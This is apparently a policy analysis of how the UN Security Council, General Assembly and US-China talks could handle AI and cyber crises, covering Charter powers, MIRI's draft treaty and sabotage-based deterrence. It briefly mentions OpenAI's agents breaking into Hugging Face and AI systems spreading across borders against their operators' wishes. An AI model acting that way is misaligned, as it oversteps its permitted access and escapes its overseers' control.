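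Switzerland saw no need for new norms on AI, because the existing ones are not specific to any technology. That is a reasonable answer for attacks, but it does not address the wording on intent and malice. France wanted the thematic groups to work out how the norms apply to AI. It also warned of a new divide between countries that can access the most capable models or judge their risks and countries that can do neither.

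Brazil and China wanted the UN to do more. Brazil asked states to move into the UN the talks on AI and ransomware now held in smaller groups elsewhere, which it called "echo chambers". China suggested that states consider global standards and a system for testing the risks of large AI models. It criticised leaving the matter to private companies or to a "small circle" of governments. But China also insisted that the first thematic group take up a topic only by consensus, or else let each country raise its own, so its proposal on testing could easily stall.

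Russia and the United States also disagreed about what the Assembly's process should eventually produce. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from the Russian information-security association NAMIB, reports that Russia's delegation pressed for legally binding agreements. The United States wanted states to carry out the eleven norms and ruled out a binding agreement, which it called impossible as long as some of the states present were attacking others.

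The July meeting also weakened the argument that the Council would turn cyber incidents into exchanges of accusations, because states traded accusations in the Assembly's forum too. Iran accused the United States and Israel of launching more than 100 cyberattacks a day on its infrastructure during the fighting in February 2026. Israel replied that Iran attacked hospitals, and the American delegate promised to make countries that use cyberspace to hurt others "pay a heavy price". France blamed Russia's security service for more than ten years of attacks, and Ukraine described Russian cyber operations as part of the war against it.

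Russia called such charges fabricated. It complained that its accusers had offered no evidence and had not used the Points of Contact Directory, although Germany said it had protested to Russia directly. The meeting had no procedure for establishing who was right, and the chair returned to a long list of speakers. The Council may be no better at settling such disputes, but keeping the subject in the Assembly doesn't prevent them.

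### The Assembly's two AI bodies

The Assembly has much less to build on when the danger comes from AI itself. It added the effect of science and technology on international security to its agenda in 1988, and the Secretary-General has reported on the subject since 2017, but states have no standing negotiation about it. The Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024, but Security Council Report describes that discussion as still at an early stage.

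The General Assembly has two recent bodies dedicated to AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both come from the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on UN reform that the Assembly adopted in September 2024, and Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025 settled how they work. The panel's forty members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits in a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. At the Global Dialogue, governments and others discuss how to cooperate. Neither body can inspect a company or settle a dispute, and both cover only the non-military side of AI.

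A cross-border accident fits the panel's remit reasonably well. The panel has already examined how OpenAI's agents coordinated during the break-in at Hugging Face, and its assessment of a similar event could help a government that doubts a rival's account. An AI-assisted attack by a state would go to the Global Mechanism as a cyber matter.

The General Assembly could debate a preventive crisis in general terms, but none of its specialised bodies has the task of dealing with one. The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue could not take up the military side of a rival's AI project, and several states do not want the Global Mechanism to govern AI at all. Civilian and military AI are also hard to separate, because the same model can write a company's software and help an army plan an attack.

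Moving the subject to the Assembly would not satisfy the United States either. In a September 2025 debate, the US representative rejected "centralized control" of AI by international bodies in general, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. In the same debate, China urged states to reach a consensus on global AI governance.

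### Small arms as a model

The Assembly and the Council have both dealt with small arms, such as rifles and other weapons that one or two people can carry. Security Council Report suggests this as a guide to how they might share this subject, but warns that the two cases aren't directly analogous.

In July 2001, states at a conference convened by the General Assembly adopted a Programme of Action against the illicit trade in small arms and light weapons. They promised to regulate these weapons at home, guard their stockpiles, mark weapons so that investigators could trace them, and help one another. They also agreed to cooperate with UN bodies in carrying out the Security Council's arms embargoes. The programme remains the main global framework on small arms.

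The Council's part was to apply controls in particular wars. It banned arms supplies to certain countries or armed groups and appointed experts to find smuggling routes. In some cases it froze the assets of people who broke an embargo or barred them from travelling. It also had peacekeepers help disarm fighters in places such as Liberia, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Egypt's objection would have little force here, because the Council was responding to specific conflicts under a framework that all states had helped to write.

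The Council was already imposing arms embargoes when it held its first debate on small arms in 1999, two years before the Programme of Action. Some states worried then that it was going beyond its role, as some do now about cyber operations. It issued six presidential statements on small arms by 2007, then largely dropped the general subject for several years. It adopted its first resolution on the subject only in 2013, 14 years after the first debate. The Council first met informally on cyber operations in 2016, so the same interval would put its first general resolution on them in 2030.

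The comparison with guns fails because the Council's methods depend on weapons being physical objects. A rifle has a serial number and has to cross a border, so inspectors can trace it and customs officers can seize it. Attackers can copy a hacking tool in seconds, and many such tools are cheap or free, so peacekeepers can't collect them the way they collect guns from a militia. An expert panel investigating a cyberattack would have to rely on clues in a network, which may be false, rather than on a physical object such as a crate of rifles. The Council would also depend on governments to make the companies that run the networks cooperate.

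The likely culprits in cyber operations also include permanent members, whereas the Council used its small-arms tools mostly in civil wars in countries without a veto. In July 2026, delegates accused two permanent members, Russia and the United States, of major cyber operations, and China complained that an unnamed state was threatening its critical infrastructure.

A more modest version of the model that adds cyber tasks to the mandates of sanctions experts and peacekeepers would still work. Governments have suggested ways to connect the Council and the General Assembly. Slovenia proposed that the Council consider the Secretary-General's reports to the Assembly on cyber threats. Mexico cited the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, as an example of a commission that can send recommendations directly to either body.

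### Slow, voluntary and unable to give orders

Critics of relying on the Assembly first object that it is slow. The subject had been on its agenda for 17 years when the experts listed the eleven norms, and states took another seven to agree on a directory of officials to call in an emergency. The Global Mechanism's thematic groups first meet nine months after its organisational session. If cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February, they will nearly quadruple in that time.

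Consensus also produces weak texts. The negotiators of the Pact for the Future deleted a passage on the misuse of digital technologies, including AI, that would have repeated the norm against damaging critical infrastructure. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that many delegations were frustrated with the gap between agreed language and concrete action in the earlier working group. The thematic groups are supposed to help by giving specialists time for detailed work, but the Global Mechanism's rules let governments object to outside organisations that want to take part. In 2026, governments objected to organisations including the Royal Institute of International Affairs, a British think tank. By contrast, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council in September.

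A second complaint is that the norms are voluntary. Governments that break them face criticism and perhaps sanctions from individual states or the European Union, but the norms carry no penalty of their own. Supporters can fairly answer that a shared standard makes it easier to say what a state did wrong, and that the Council would need one too. The standard would be more useful if states also agreed on how to establish the facts. In July, Cuba asked for the UN system to determine impartially where attacks come from, but no UN body now does this.

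Above all, the Assembly can't order a state to stop an attack, hand over evidence or admit inspectors. If an attack shuts down its power grid, a government can use the Assembly's work to find the right official to call, cite the norm the attacker broke and ask other states for help. If the attacker ignores this, the government will have to seek a binding order from the Council, where the attacker may have a veto.

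## The case for agreements among the leading AI states

The United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council order against them. Some people conclude that the UN is the wrong place to start, and that the few states with frontier AI should deal with one another directly. In practice this mostly means talks between the United States and China, because they are well ahead of everyone else.

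The Trump administration and some researchers who think advanced AI could cause human extinction both favour agreements among the leading AI states, for nearly opposite reasons. The administration rejects international control of AI and prefers to make its own deals with other governments. The researchers want very strict control, but under a treaty with its own council and inspectors rather than under the Security Council.

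### The American case against international control

The United States took a different view in December 2024, when it held the Council's presidency and called a meeting on AI. Secretary of State Antony Blinken, who chaired it, warned that hackers could use AI to make attacks more destructive and harder to trace. According to the United Nations transcript, he wanted Council members to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". He therefore treated enforcement as a proper aim for Council members, though he didn't say how they would achieve it. Most of the measures he listed were American-led and didn't involve the Council, such as safety promises from companies and military guidelines that nearly 60 governments had accepted.

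Donald Trump took office the following month. At a United Nations debate in September 2025, the US representative, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control" of AI. According to the UN transcript, he argued that broad regulation concentrates power, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that somebody will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He called "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation that gets in the way of progress. Instead of global rules, he offered to export complete American AI packages to allies and trading partners, which could build their own national systems on them.

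Kratsios's worry about concentrated power is reasonable. A body strong enough to license every large AI project in the world could do great harm in the wrong hands. But his argument has little force against a procedure for calming crises. If the Council asked two governments to hold back while they worked out whose AI system was in a military network, nobody would gain control over AI. Kratsios conceded that improper use of AI can weaken deterrence and destabilise relations between states, but he proposed no international procedure to deal with this. Exports to friendly countries wouldn't help much in a serious crisis, since the opposing state is unlikely to be a customer.

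Kratsios returned to the Council in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the summer's incidents had not changed the American position. He said international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported. He also told the members that the speed of AI progress was no reason for international controls, according to the Russian state outlet RT's *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026). He objected to global governance but not to dialogue, and two days later the White House announced an agreement with China on AI incidents.

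### A treaty with a council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, wants the opposite of what Kratsios wants. It believes that anyone who builds superhuman AI with current methods will most likely cause a catastrophe. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft agreement under which states would stop anyone within their borders from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans.

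According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the main limits apply to training, the process of building a model by running calculations on specialised chips. Signatories would have to report any training run above 10²² calculations and forbid any above 10²⁴. OpenAI used more than 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, a leading model released in 2023, so the ceiling is less than a tenth of that. The draft also restricts research that would greatly reduce the number of calculations training requires, because otherwise developers could build dangerous systems while staying under the ceiling.

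An Executive Council would run the agreement. At first, and perhaps permanently, its only members would be the United States and China, and they would have to decide unanimously. They would set the budget, approve certain inspections and appoint the head of a technical body, which would do the daily work. The head could tighten or otherwise change the key thresholds alone in an emergency, but only for thirty days.

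Inspectors would mainly monitor chips, since only a few companies can make the advanced ones. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility. A developer planning a training run large enough to report would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the calculations involved. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and the technical body could pause it later. A signatory that suspected cheating could request a "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit by neutral inspectors. Both governments would also keep using their own intelligence services, and whistleblowers could report confidentially.

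A state accused of a violation would have five days to answer. If the Executive Council confirmed the violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. If signatories had credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence, including a state that hadn't joined, they could also take "protective actions", ranging from trade restrictions and visa bans to cyber or military attacks on the facilities. Except in an emergency, attackers would have to exhaust other means first. They would also have to limit the damage, explain themselves publicly and stop once the project stopped. The Executive Council would then review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate.

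This design shares the Security Council's best-known weakness, the veto. If both members must agree to a challenge inspection, the United States can block one in Texas and China can block one in Inner Mongolia. Neither is likely to vote to confirm its own violation. The monitoring would still make cheating harder to hide, which is a major benefit. But if the two governments disagree about whether one has cheated, the accuser can only withdraw from the agreement, which takes twelve months' notice, or act alone.

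The Security Council has only a small part in these proposals. MIRI lists an appeal to it among the protective actions, alongside trade restrictions, and cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for lawful military action. The Council would not oversee the agreement or receive regular reports. An appeal might work against a third country with a secret data centre, but not against either of the two founders, because both have a veto. An alternative draft treaty for a superintelligence agency copies the Council's membership more closely. It gives the five permanent members their own seats on a 15-member executive council, alongside ten elected members. But a simple majority can approve an inspection, so no permanent member could block one alone. This rule is better for inspections, but it would be harder to persuade Washington or Beijing to accept it.

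Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2026) believe the agreement they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but they concede that the political will doesn't exist. They add that advances in AI could make it less effective. Each year of delay therefore weakens the agreement, because more efficient training methods make a limit based on chips easier to evade.

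### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

States might also hold back without a treaty, because they fear what their rivals would do. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, makes this argument and calls the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

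Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think none of the leading AI states can count on a dash for superintelligence succeeding, because each already knows that its rivals would have reason to stop the project and ways to do it. The rivals would fear domination if the state kept control of the system, and disaster if it lost control. They could bribe an insider to spoil the training run, attack the computers that control the data centre's power and cooling, or, as a last resort, bomb the building.

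They treat the preventive crisis as a safeguard because the threat of one is supposed to keep everybody cautious. They know it could go wrong, so they advise states to make clear in advance which projects would provoke sabotage and how a confrontation might escalate. They also want large data centres built far from cities, and inspections that could reassure a rival without exposing a company's secrets.

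Deterrence of this kind needs a good deal of communication, probably more than nuclear deterrence does. Satellites can detect a missile launch within moments, but a training run for a dangerous model may look much like one for a harmless product. A government that misreads a rival's project may attack without cause, and one that fails to detect the project won't deter the rival. Data centres also catch fire and training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and a nervous government could mistake either for sabotage. Before retaliating, it would need some way to ask its rival what had happened and some reason to believe the answer.

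Two rival governments could use a direct line to ask each other what they are building, but the line alone would give neither a reason to believe the answer. An outside party might provide one, whether inspectors under a treaty like MIRI's or an agency reporting to the Security Council. The deterrence argument itself does not require the Council, but it is much less reassuring if the rivals have no trusted way to find out what the other is building.

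### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials argued in July that such talks would serve the United States by giving it valuable insight into China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. China would presumably gain similar insight into the United States.

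The first discussion took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump then received Xi Jinping, China's president, on a state visit. On 25 September the White House announced that the two countries would have a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence", with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese government published nearly the same text a day later.

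The US text says "super intelligence" where the Chinese text says "AI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The agreement therefore isn't about superintelligence in MIRI's sense, and it doesn't limit anyone's training runs. The passages that ChinaTechNews quotes from the two governments also don't define an incident. The two sides could easily disagree over whether a company's AI agent in a Chinese server, or a stolen model, counts as one.

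On 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had declared the dialogue launched. It is unusual for a finance minister to announce talks on loss of control of AI, but these talks grew out of trade negotiations. They may therefore suffer when trade relations do, and a tariff dispute could easily interrupt discussions that both governments need about AI accidents.

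MIRI has sketched how the two countries might reach the agreement it proposes in stages. They would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. Next they would open secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, tell each other about their most consequential systems and give notice of major training runs. Only then would they negotiate limits that inspectors could check. With the September deal, Washington and Beijing have agreed on part of the second stage, the channel, but they have announced none of the promises in the first.

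That is still more than the Security Council has managed, and it took four months from one summit to the next. The channel would be most useful in a cross-border AI accident. If one state launched an AI-assisted attack on the other, or feared that the other had a secret project, the channel's usefulness would be limited by the information people were willing to share through it.

### The flaws in the world's encryption

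An episode in December 2026 showed what happens when one leading state handles a worldwide AI security problem alone. On 2 December three US agencies disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, told operators of the most sensitive US government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that is also meant to resist future quantum computers.

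Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Both companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret. They plan to move their own systems to the new encryption by mid-2027.

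The dispute is about what the NSA asked for in return. On 3 December The New York Times reported that the agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause and adds that it is unclear whether every company complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. The NSA denied that it was slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*) but did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The companies' statement does not mention a request, but it endorses the view that slowing legitimate research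 won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

People who would leave AI to the leading states can point to several things that went well here. The companies told a government that had the experts to understand the problem, while the UN has no equivalent of the NSA's mathematicians. By VandeHei's account, the secret was kept for months. Defenders then got a public warning and a set of standards to move to. Warning all fifteen Security Council members would have carried the risk described earlier, that some of them would exploit the flaws first.

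Supporters of an international mechanism can point out that the whole world uses this encryption, while the companies' statement mentions consulting only one government. That government employs some of the world's best codebreakers, who might want other countries to stay vulnerable a little longer. There is no evidence that the NSA delayed the warning for this reason, but foreign governments can't check, which is enough to cause suspicion. Clark and Roussi (2026), in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus*, report that even European officials and researchers, whose countries are US allies, fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge whether their own systems are secure.

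The secrecy also has critics in the US. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the US government won't say which encryption is affected and that, as he understands it, the experts who know are sworn to secrecy. The NSA published a list of methods to remove from its most sensitive networks, but did not say that anyone had broken them. Hospitals and banks abroad therefore have to guess how urgently to replace their systems.

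The episode is a much stronger argument for keeping methods secret than for letting one government alone hold the facts. A small group of outside experts from several countries could have checked the findings and confirmed the American advice without publishing anything an attacker could use. Anthropic did something similar with separate research on a different kind of cryptography, showing it to outside cryptographers as well as the US government before publishing it in November. The Security Council could not have judged the mathematics, and a public meeting about it might have done harm.

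The case is also mixed evidence for the deterrence argument. If American companies could keep these discoveries quiet for months, a rival may not notice a dangerous AI project in time to sabotage it. But US officials apparently thought Chinese spies could access the work, which suggests that the leading states know more about each other's AI research than they admit.

The US government was trying to keep the findings from China while setting up a channel with China for AI incidents, so this was not an example of agreement among the leading AI states. Because weak encryption threatens Chinese banks as much as American ones, the two countries shared an interest in fixing it, but each also had an interest in intercepting the other's communications.

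### States with no seat at the table

Most governments would have no part in an agreement between the United States and China but would be affected by it. In the Council's September 2025 debate, Sierra Leone's foreign minister called for a global framework to limit the power that a few countries and private companies hold over everyone else. He described the subject as "visceral" for Africans because earlier inventions, including ocean-going ships and gunpowder, had reached the continent as instruments of slavery and conquest. Pakistan's defence minister told the same meeting that developing countries need a voice in AI governance and that this governance should rest on the UN's legitimacy.

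Supporters of direct talks can fairly reply that Sierra Leone can't stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous model, however many votes it has, but the American and Chinese governments can. If they agree to do so, everyone is safer. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their nuclear arms treaties without other countries, and those countries still benefited from the reduction in warheads. The Security Council isn't very representative either.

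This works well for an incident channel or for limits that the two powers place on themselves. Sierra Leone loses nothing if Trump and Xi can reach each other quickly. It works much less well for MIRI's agreement, which would also place limits on other countries. Non-nuclear states accepted unequal terms in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. MIRI's draft would leave today's safe AI applications available and let every signatory send representatives to the division that controls research, but only the Executive Council could amend the agreement. If Sierra Leone joined, a university there with computers over the 16-chip limit would have to move them to a monitored facility, under rules that only the United States and China could change.

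## What the UN Charter lets the Council do

The United States and China have both ratified the United Nations Charter, so the Security Council needs no new treaty to have authority over a crisis between them. The Council's powers range from asking questions to authorising war. If no permanent member objects, these powers cover most of what a crisis over advanced AI would require. They are least certain to apply to a dangerous AI project that has not yet harmed anybody.

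### Why rules from 1945 apply to AI

The Charter doesn't mention computers, but whether its main rules on peace and security apply depends on what an act does, not on the tools used. Article 2(4), for example, forbids the threat or use of force against another state without naming any weapon. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed".

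UNIDIR's *Unpacking the UN OEWG on ICT in the Context of International Security* (2026) recounts that a UN expert group first recognised in 2013 that the UN Charter applies to cyber operations, and that governments have accepted this since. According to Security Council Report, the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI also assume that the Charter applies throughout the life of an AI system.

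States agree less about other rules. Some governments question how the laws of war, or the duty to respect other states' sovereignty, apply online, as the legal scholar Talita de Souza Dias explains in *Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations* (2021), the most detailed study of the Council's cyber powers. These disagreements hinder the Council less than they would a court, because the Council can find a threat to the peace without finding that anyone broke the law.

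### Raising the alarm and investigating

Article 35 lets any UN member bring a dispute or dangerous situation to the Council, even one in which it has no part. Sierra Leone, for example, could report a confrontation between the United States and China over an AI project. Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring any matter that, in his opinion, may threaten international peace. António Guterres used it in December 2023 over the war in Gaza. AI companies and scientists have no such right, so a laboratory that lost control of a system would have to persuade a government or the Secretary-General to bring the matter to the Council.

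Under Article 34, the Council may then investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to "international friction". De Souza Dias defines a dispute as a claim about law or fact that another party opposes. A situation is broader and includes the events and relations that come before a dispute, but it still has to be specific. Ransomware in general would be too vague to investigate, but a single ransomware attack or a series of them would qualify. By the same reasoning, the Council could investigate a particular AI project that had alarmed a neighbouring state, but not "advanced AI" in general.

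Nobody has to prove responsibility first, because a disagreement about it can itself be the dispute. In 2021 the United States blamed Russia for the SolarWinds hack and imposed sanctions. The intruders had used a software company's product to get into the systems of American government agencies and many companies. Russia denied involvement and called the sanctions illegal. De Souza Dias points out that even if the Russian government had nothing to do with the hack, the two countries could still have a dispute over whether it should have stopped people from using its territory for the attack.

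Article 34 allows the Council to investigate but does not expressly oblige anyone to let the investigators in. Lawyers disagree about whether the Council could demand cooperation at this stage. In practice, it would need the host government's consent or a decision under Chapter VII.

### Recommending a settlement

Article 33 requires the parties to a dispute likely to endanger international peace to try negotiation, mediation, arbitration or some other peaceful method of their choice, and the Council can call on them to do so. Article 36 lets the Council recommend a particular method at any stage. If the parties fail to settle the dispute, Article 37 requires them to refer it to the Council, which can recommend the terms of a settlement. Article 38 lets the Council make recommendations on any dispute if all the parties ask, even one that isn't likely to endanger peace.

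After an AI accident, the Council might use Article 36 to suggest that both governments let neutral engineers examine the company's records. If that failed, it could propose under Article 37 that one government pay for the damage and the other call off its retaliation, though both governments could refuse either proposal.

Under the Charter, the Council should also take into account that legal disputes should generally go to the International Court of Justice. One government, in a national position collected in the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of governments' cyber policies, accepts this for cyber disputes but notes that the court would need jurisdiction. This is a serious obstacle because the United Kingdom is the only permanent member that accepts the court's jurisdiction in advance. De Souza Dias also doubts that the court suits disputes with very technical facts, because the result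 would depend on appointed experts whom the parties may not trust. An advisory opinion on how the law applies to cyber operations would avoid some of these problems.

### What counts as a threat to the peace

Before the Council can give orders under Chapter VII, it normally has to make one of three findings under Article 39: that something threatens the peace, that somebody has already breached it, or that a state has committed aggression. It has rarely found a breach of the peace, and only in armed confrontations such as Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Aggression is the gravest of the three findings and usually means a serious use of military force by one state against another. A "threat to the peace" is much broader, and the Council has applied the term to terrorism, piracy, arms trafficking and food crises, among other things.

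*From State Security to Human Security* describes this as a shift from protecting states to protecting people. It argues that the wider view allows earlier responses to more kinds of danger, though politics among the members still limits those responses.

The Council applied the idea of a threat to peace furthest from war in its response to Ebola. In September 2014, when the disease had killed more than 2,000 people in West Africa, resolution 2177 declared the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak a threat to international peace and security, though no state had attacked another and no person had caused the outbreak on purpose. According to the notes to *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025), the Council acted within a month of a request for coordinated help. The resolution used the Council's strongest label but rather mild measures. It called on states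 to send medical aid and lift general travel restrictions, and it did not mention Chapter VII or impose sanctions.

The Council used weaker language for COVID-19, which killed far more people. Resolution 2532, adopted in July 2020, described the pandemic as "likely to endanger" international peace and security. That phrase comes from Chapter VI, which uses it for disputes that the Council may investigate and try to settle. The resolution still demanded a ceasefire in the conflicts on the Council's agenda, but members took more than three months to agree on the text, partly because the United States and China argued over whether to mention the World Health Organization.

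The Ebola resolution is the more useful precedent for AI because it shows that a threat to the peace doesn't have to come from an enemy. An AI system that spread across borders against its operators' wishes could qualify on similar grounds. The COVID-19 resolution shows that the Council may use weaker wording even for a large danger. If it did so in an AI emergency, it could still investigate and make recommendations, but it would have a poor basis for sanctions.

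### Orders, sanctions and force

**Provisional measures.** Article 40 is probably the most useful article for calming a crisis. The Council can call on the parties to take temporary steps, before it decides on other measures, that do not affect their "rights, claims, or position". It could ask one government to suspend an AI system and keep all its records, and the other to delay any retaliation, without ruling on who was at fault. The Council must take account of a failure to comply, and it has used Article 40 to impose obligations, although the words "call upon" sound optional. In July 2006 it demanded under this article that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, five months before it imposed sanctions. Lawyers disagree about whether the Council must first make a finding under Article 39.

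**Sanctions.** Article 41 lets the Council order measures short of armed force, including cutting trade and interrupting "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". Security Council Report notes that lawyers have cited the last phrase as a basis for measures against digital networks. The list is open-ended, so the Council could also freeze a hacking group's money, ban sales of AI chips to a particular laboratory, or order all states to block an AI system's access to computers on their territory. These measures would be safer than cutting off a whole country's internet, which would disrupt its hospitals and make it harder to find out what had happened.

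**Force.** If sanctions would be inadequate, Article 42 allows action by "air, sea, or land forces", but it doesn't mention computer operations. Security Council Report describes two readings. A strict one limits the Council to those physical domains, while one based on the article's purpose would also let it authorise a cyber operation. The wording therefore clearly covers bombing a data centre but may not cover switching it off remotely. The Council has no forces of its own, so it would have to authorise willing states to carry out either operation.

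Article 51 also lets a state that suffers an armed attack use force in self-defense without waiting for the Council, though it must report what it does immediately, and the Council can still step in. De Souza Dias thinks a cyber operation that destroys or shuts down a power plant may count as an armed attack. It is much less clear whether one that knocks services offline or causes only financial loss would count. A government that wants to retaliate quickly therefore has a reason to describe the damage in military terms.

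**Binding effect.** Article 25 obliges UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. A special report by Security Council Report describes widespread uncertainty about what makes a resolution binding. The International Court of Justice, in a 1971 opinion on Namibia, rejected the view that only Chapter VII resolutions are binding, but many people assume it is correct. States disagreed again in March 2024, when the Council demanded a ceasefire in Gaza for the rest of Ramadan. The United States called the resolution non-binding, while China, Slovenia and Sierra Leone said it was binding. In an AI emergency, drafters who wanted to avoid such a dispute would write "decides" and mention Chapter VII.

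A binding Council decision can override other treaties because Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority. In 1992 Libya relied on an aviation treaty to resist handing over two suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The International Court of Justice took the provisional view that a Council resolution prevailed over that treaty. A Council order to preserve evidence about an AI system could similarly prevail over a trade agreement that protected a company's data.

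**New bodies.** Article 29 lets the Council set up whatever subsidiary bodies it needs, such as sanctions committees and, in a few cases, weapons inspectorates. De Souza Dias suggests a body with the technical expertise to handle disputes about who carried out a cyber operation. The Council could create a committee on AI under Article 29 alone, but it could make others cooperate with that committee only under Chapter VII.

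### May the Council make law for everyone?

Until 2001 the Council used its powers to deal with particular conflicts. Marschik (2005) notes that it did so even when it took unusual steps in the 1990s, such as governing territories and founding war crimes tribunals. Resolution 1373, adopted 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, instead ordered every state to freeze terrorists' assets, make financing terrorism a crime and deny terrorists shelter, with no end date. Some of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that was not yet in force. Costa Rica's representative said the Council had "enacted legislation for the rest of the international community".

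By 2004 some members expected the practice to grow. That April the Council's president, Germany's ambassador, described resolution 1373 as a first step and said he expected more work of this kind (Talmon, 2005). Later that month the Council adopted resolution 1540, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

Several governments had protested. Pakistan, then an elected member, voted for the resolution but complained of duties that national legislatures "have not freely accepted". Egypt wanted any such measure to last only until states could ratify a treaty. China also preferred a treaty in the long run but accepted the resolution as a way to fill the gap.

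Defenders of the two resolutions point out that Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace" and that nothing in Chapter VII limits the Council to one country or one war. They also argue that treaties take years to negotiate, and that because terrorists move between countries, a rule that leaves out a few states may protect nobody. Talmon rejects the idea that the Council has replaced treaties as the normal way to make international law, but does not rule out the Council making general rules. Musmeci (2023) adds that the Council has since adopted further general resolutions, and that lawyers can use what states accepted in those cases to interpret Article 41.

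Critics answer that the Charter's founders meant the Council to act as a police force rather than a legislature. The permanent members can impose duties on other states and veto any they dislike. Article 26 supports the critics on weapons. It makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments but requires it to submit them to the UN's members, which suggests that the members were meant to decide.

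Council legislation can also give governments an excuse for harsh laws at home. *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions* cites India's home minister, who told parliament that resolution 1373 obliged India to pass the Prevention of Terrorism Act of 2002. Parliament repealed the act two years later, after complaints of abuse. A government that wanted to monitor everyone using AI could make the same claim about a Council resolution on AI and terrorism.

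Wang takes the unusual middle position that the Council has no general power to legislate and misused its powers in these resolutions, but that the resolutions are still binding. Wang also finds that the Council has largely avoided new resolutions of this kind for the past decade, and considers any expansion of the practice politically impossible. The Council's failure to agree on rules for another technology supports this view. In April 2024 Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft on keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit, and a rival Russian draft failed the following month.

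The legal case for resolutions like these is fairly strong, because almost every state has treated 1373 and 1540 as binding. It is more doubtful that states would accept one on AI. Such a resolution could require every state to criminalize helping terrorists get AI systems for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It could also require states to make companies guard their most capable models against theft, report serious incidents, and keep records of what their AI agents did. De Souza Dias suggests identity checks on cryptocurrency customers to stop people evading sanctions, and the Council could require similar checks on anyone renting a large amount of computing power.

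The paperwork would be heavy for small states. According to Wang, the committee on resolution 1540 listed 64,076 possible measures in its 2016 review, or 332 for each of the UN's 193 members.

A worldwide ceiling on training runs, like the one in MIRI's draft, would be much harder to justify as Council legislation. Resolution 1540 dealt with terrorists and smugglers, while a ceiling would restrict governments' own projects, as an arms control treaty does. Critics could then make their strongest argument from Article 26.

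### Limits on the Council's power

Article 24(2) requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles, which include justice, equality between states and respect for human rights. These are broad enough to leave the Council wide discretion. But in 1995 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Tadić case that the Charter does not place the Council above the law. It then examined whether the Council had the power to create the tribunal, and decided that it did.

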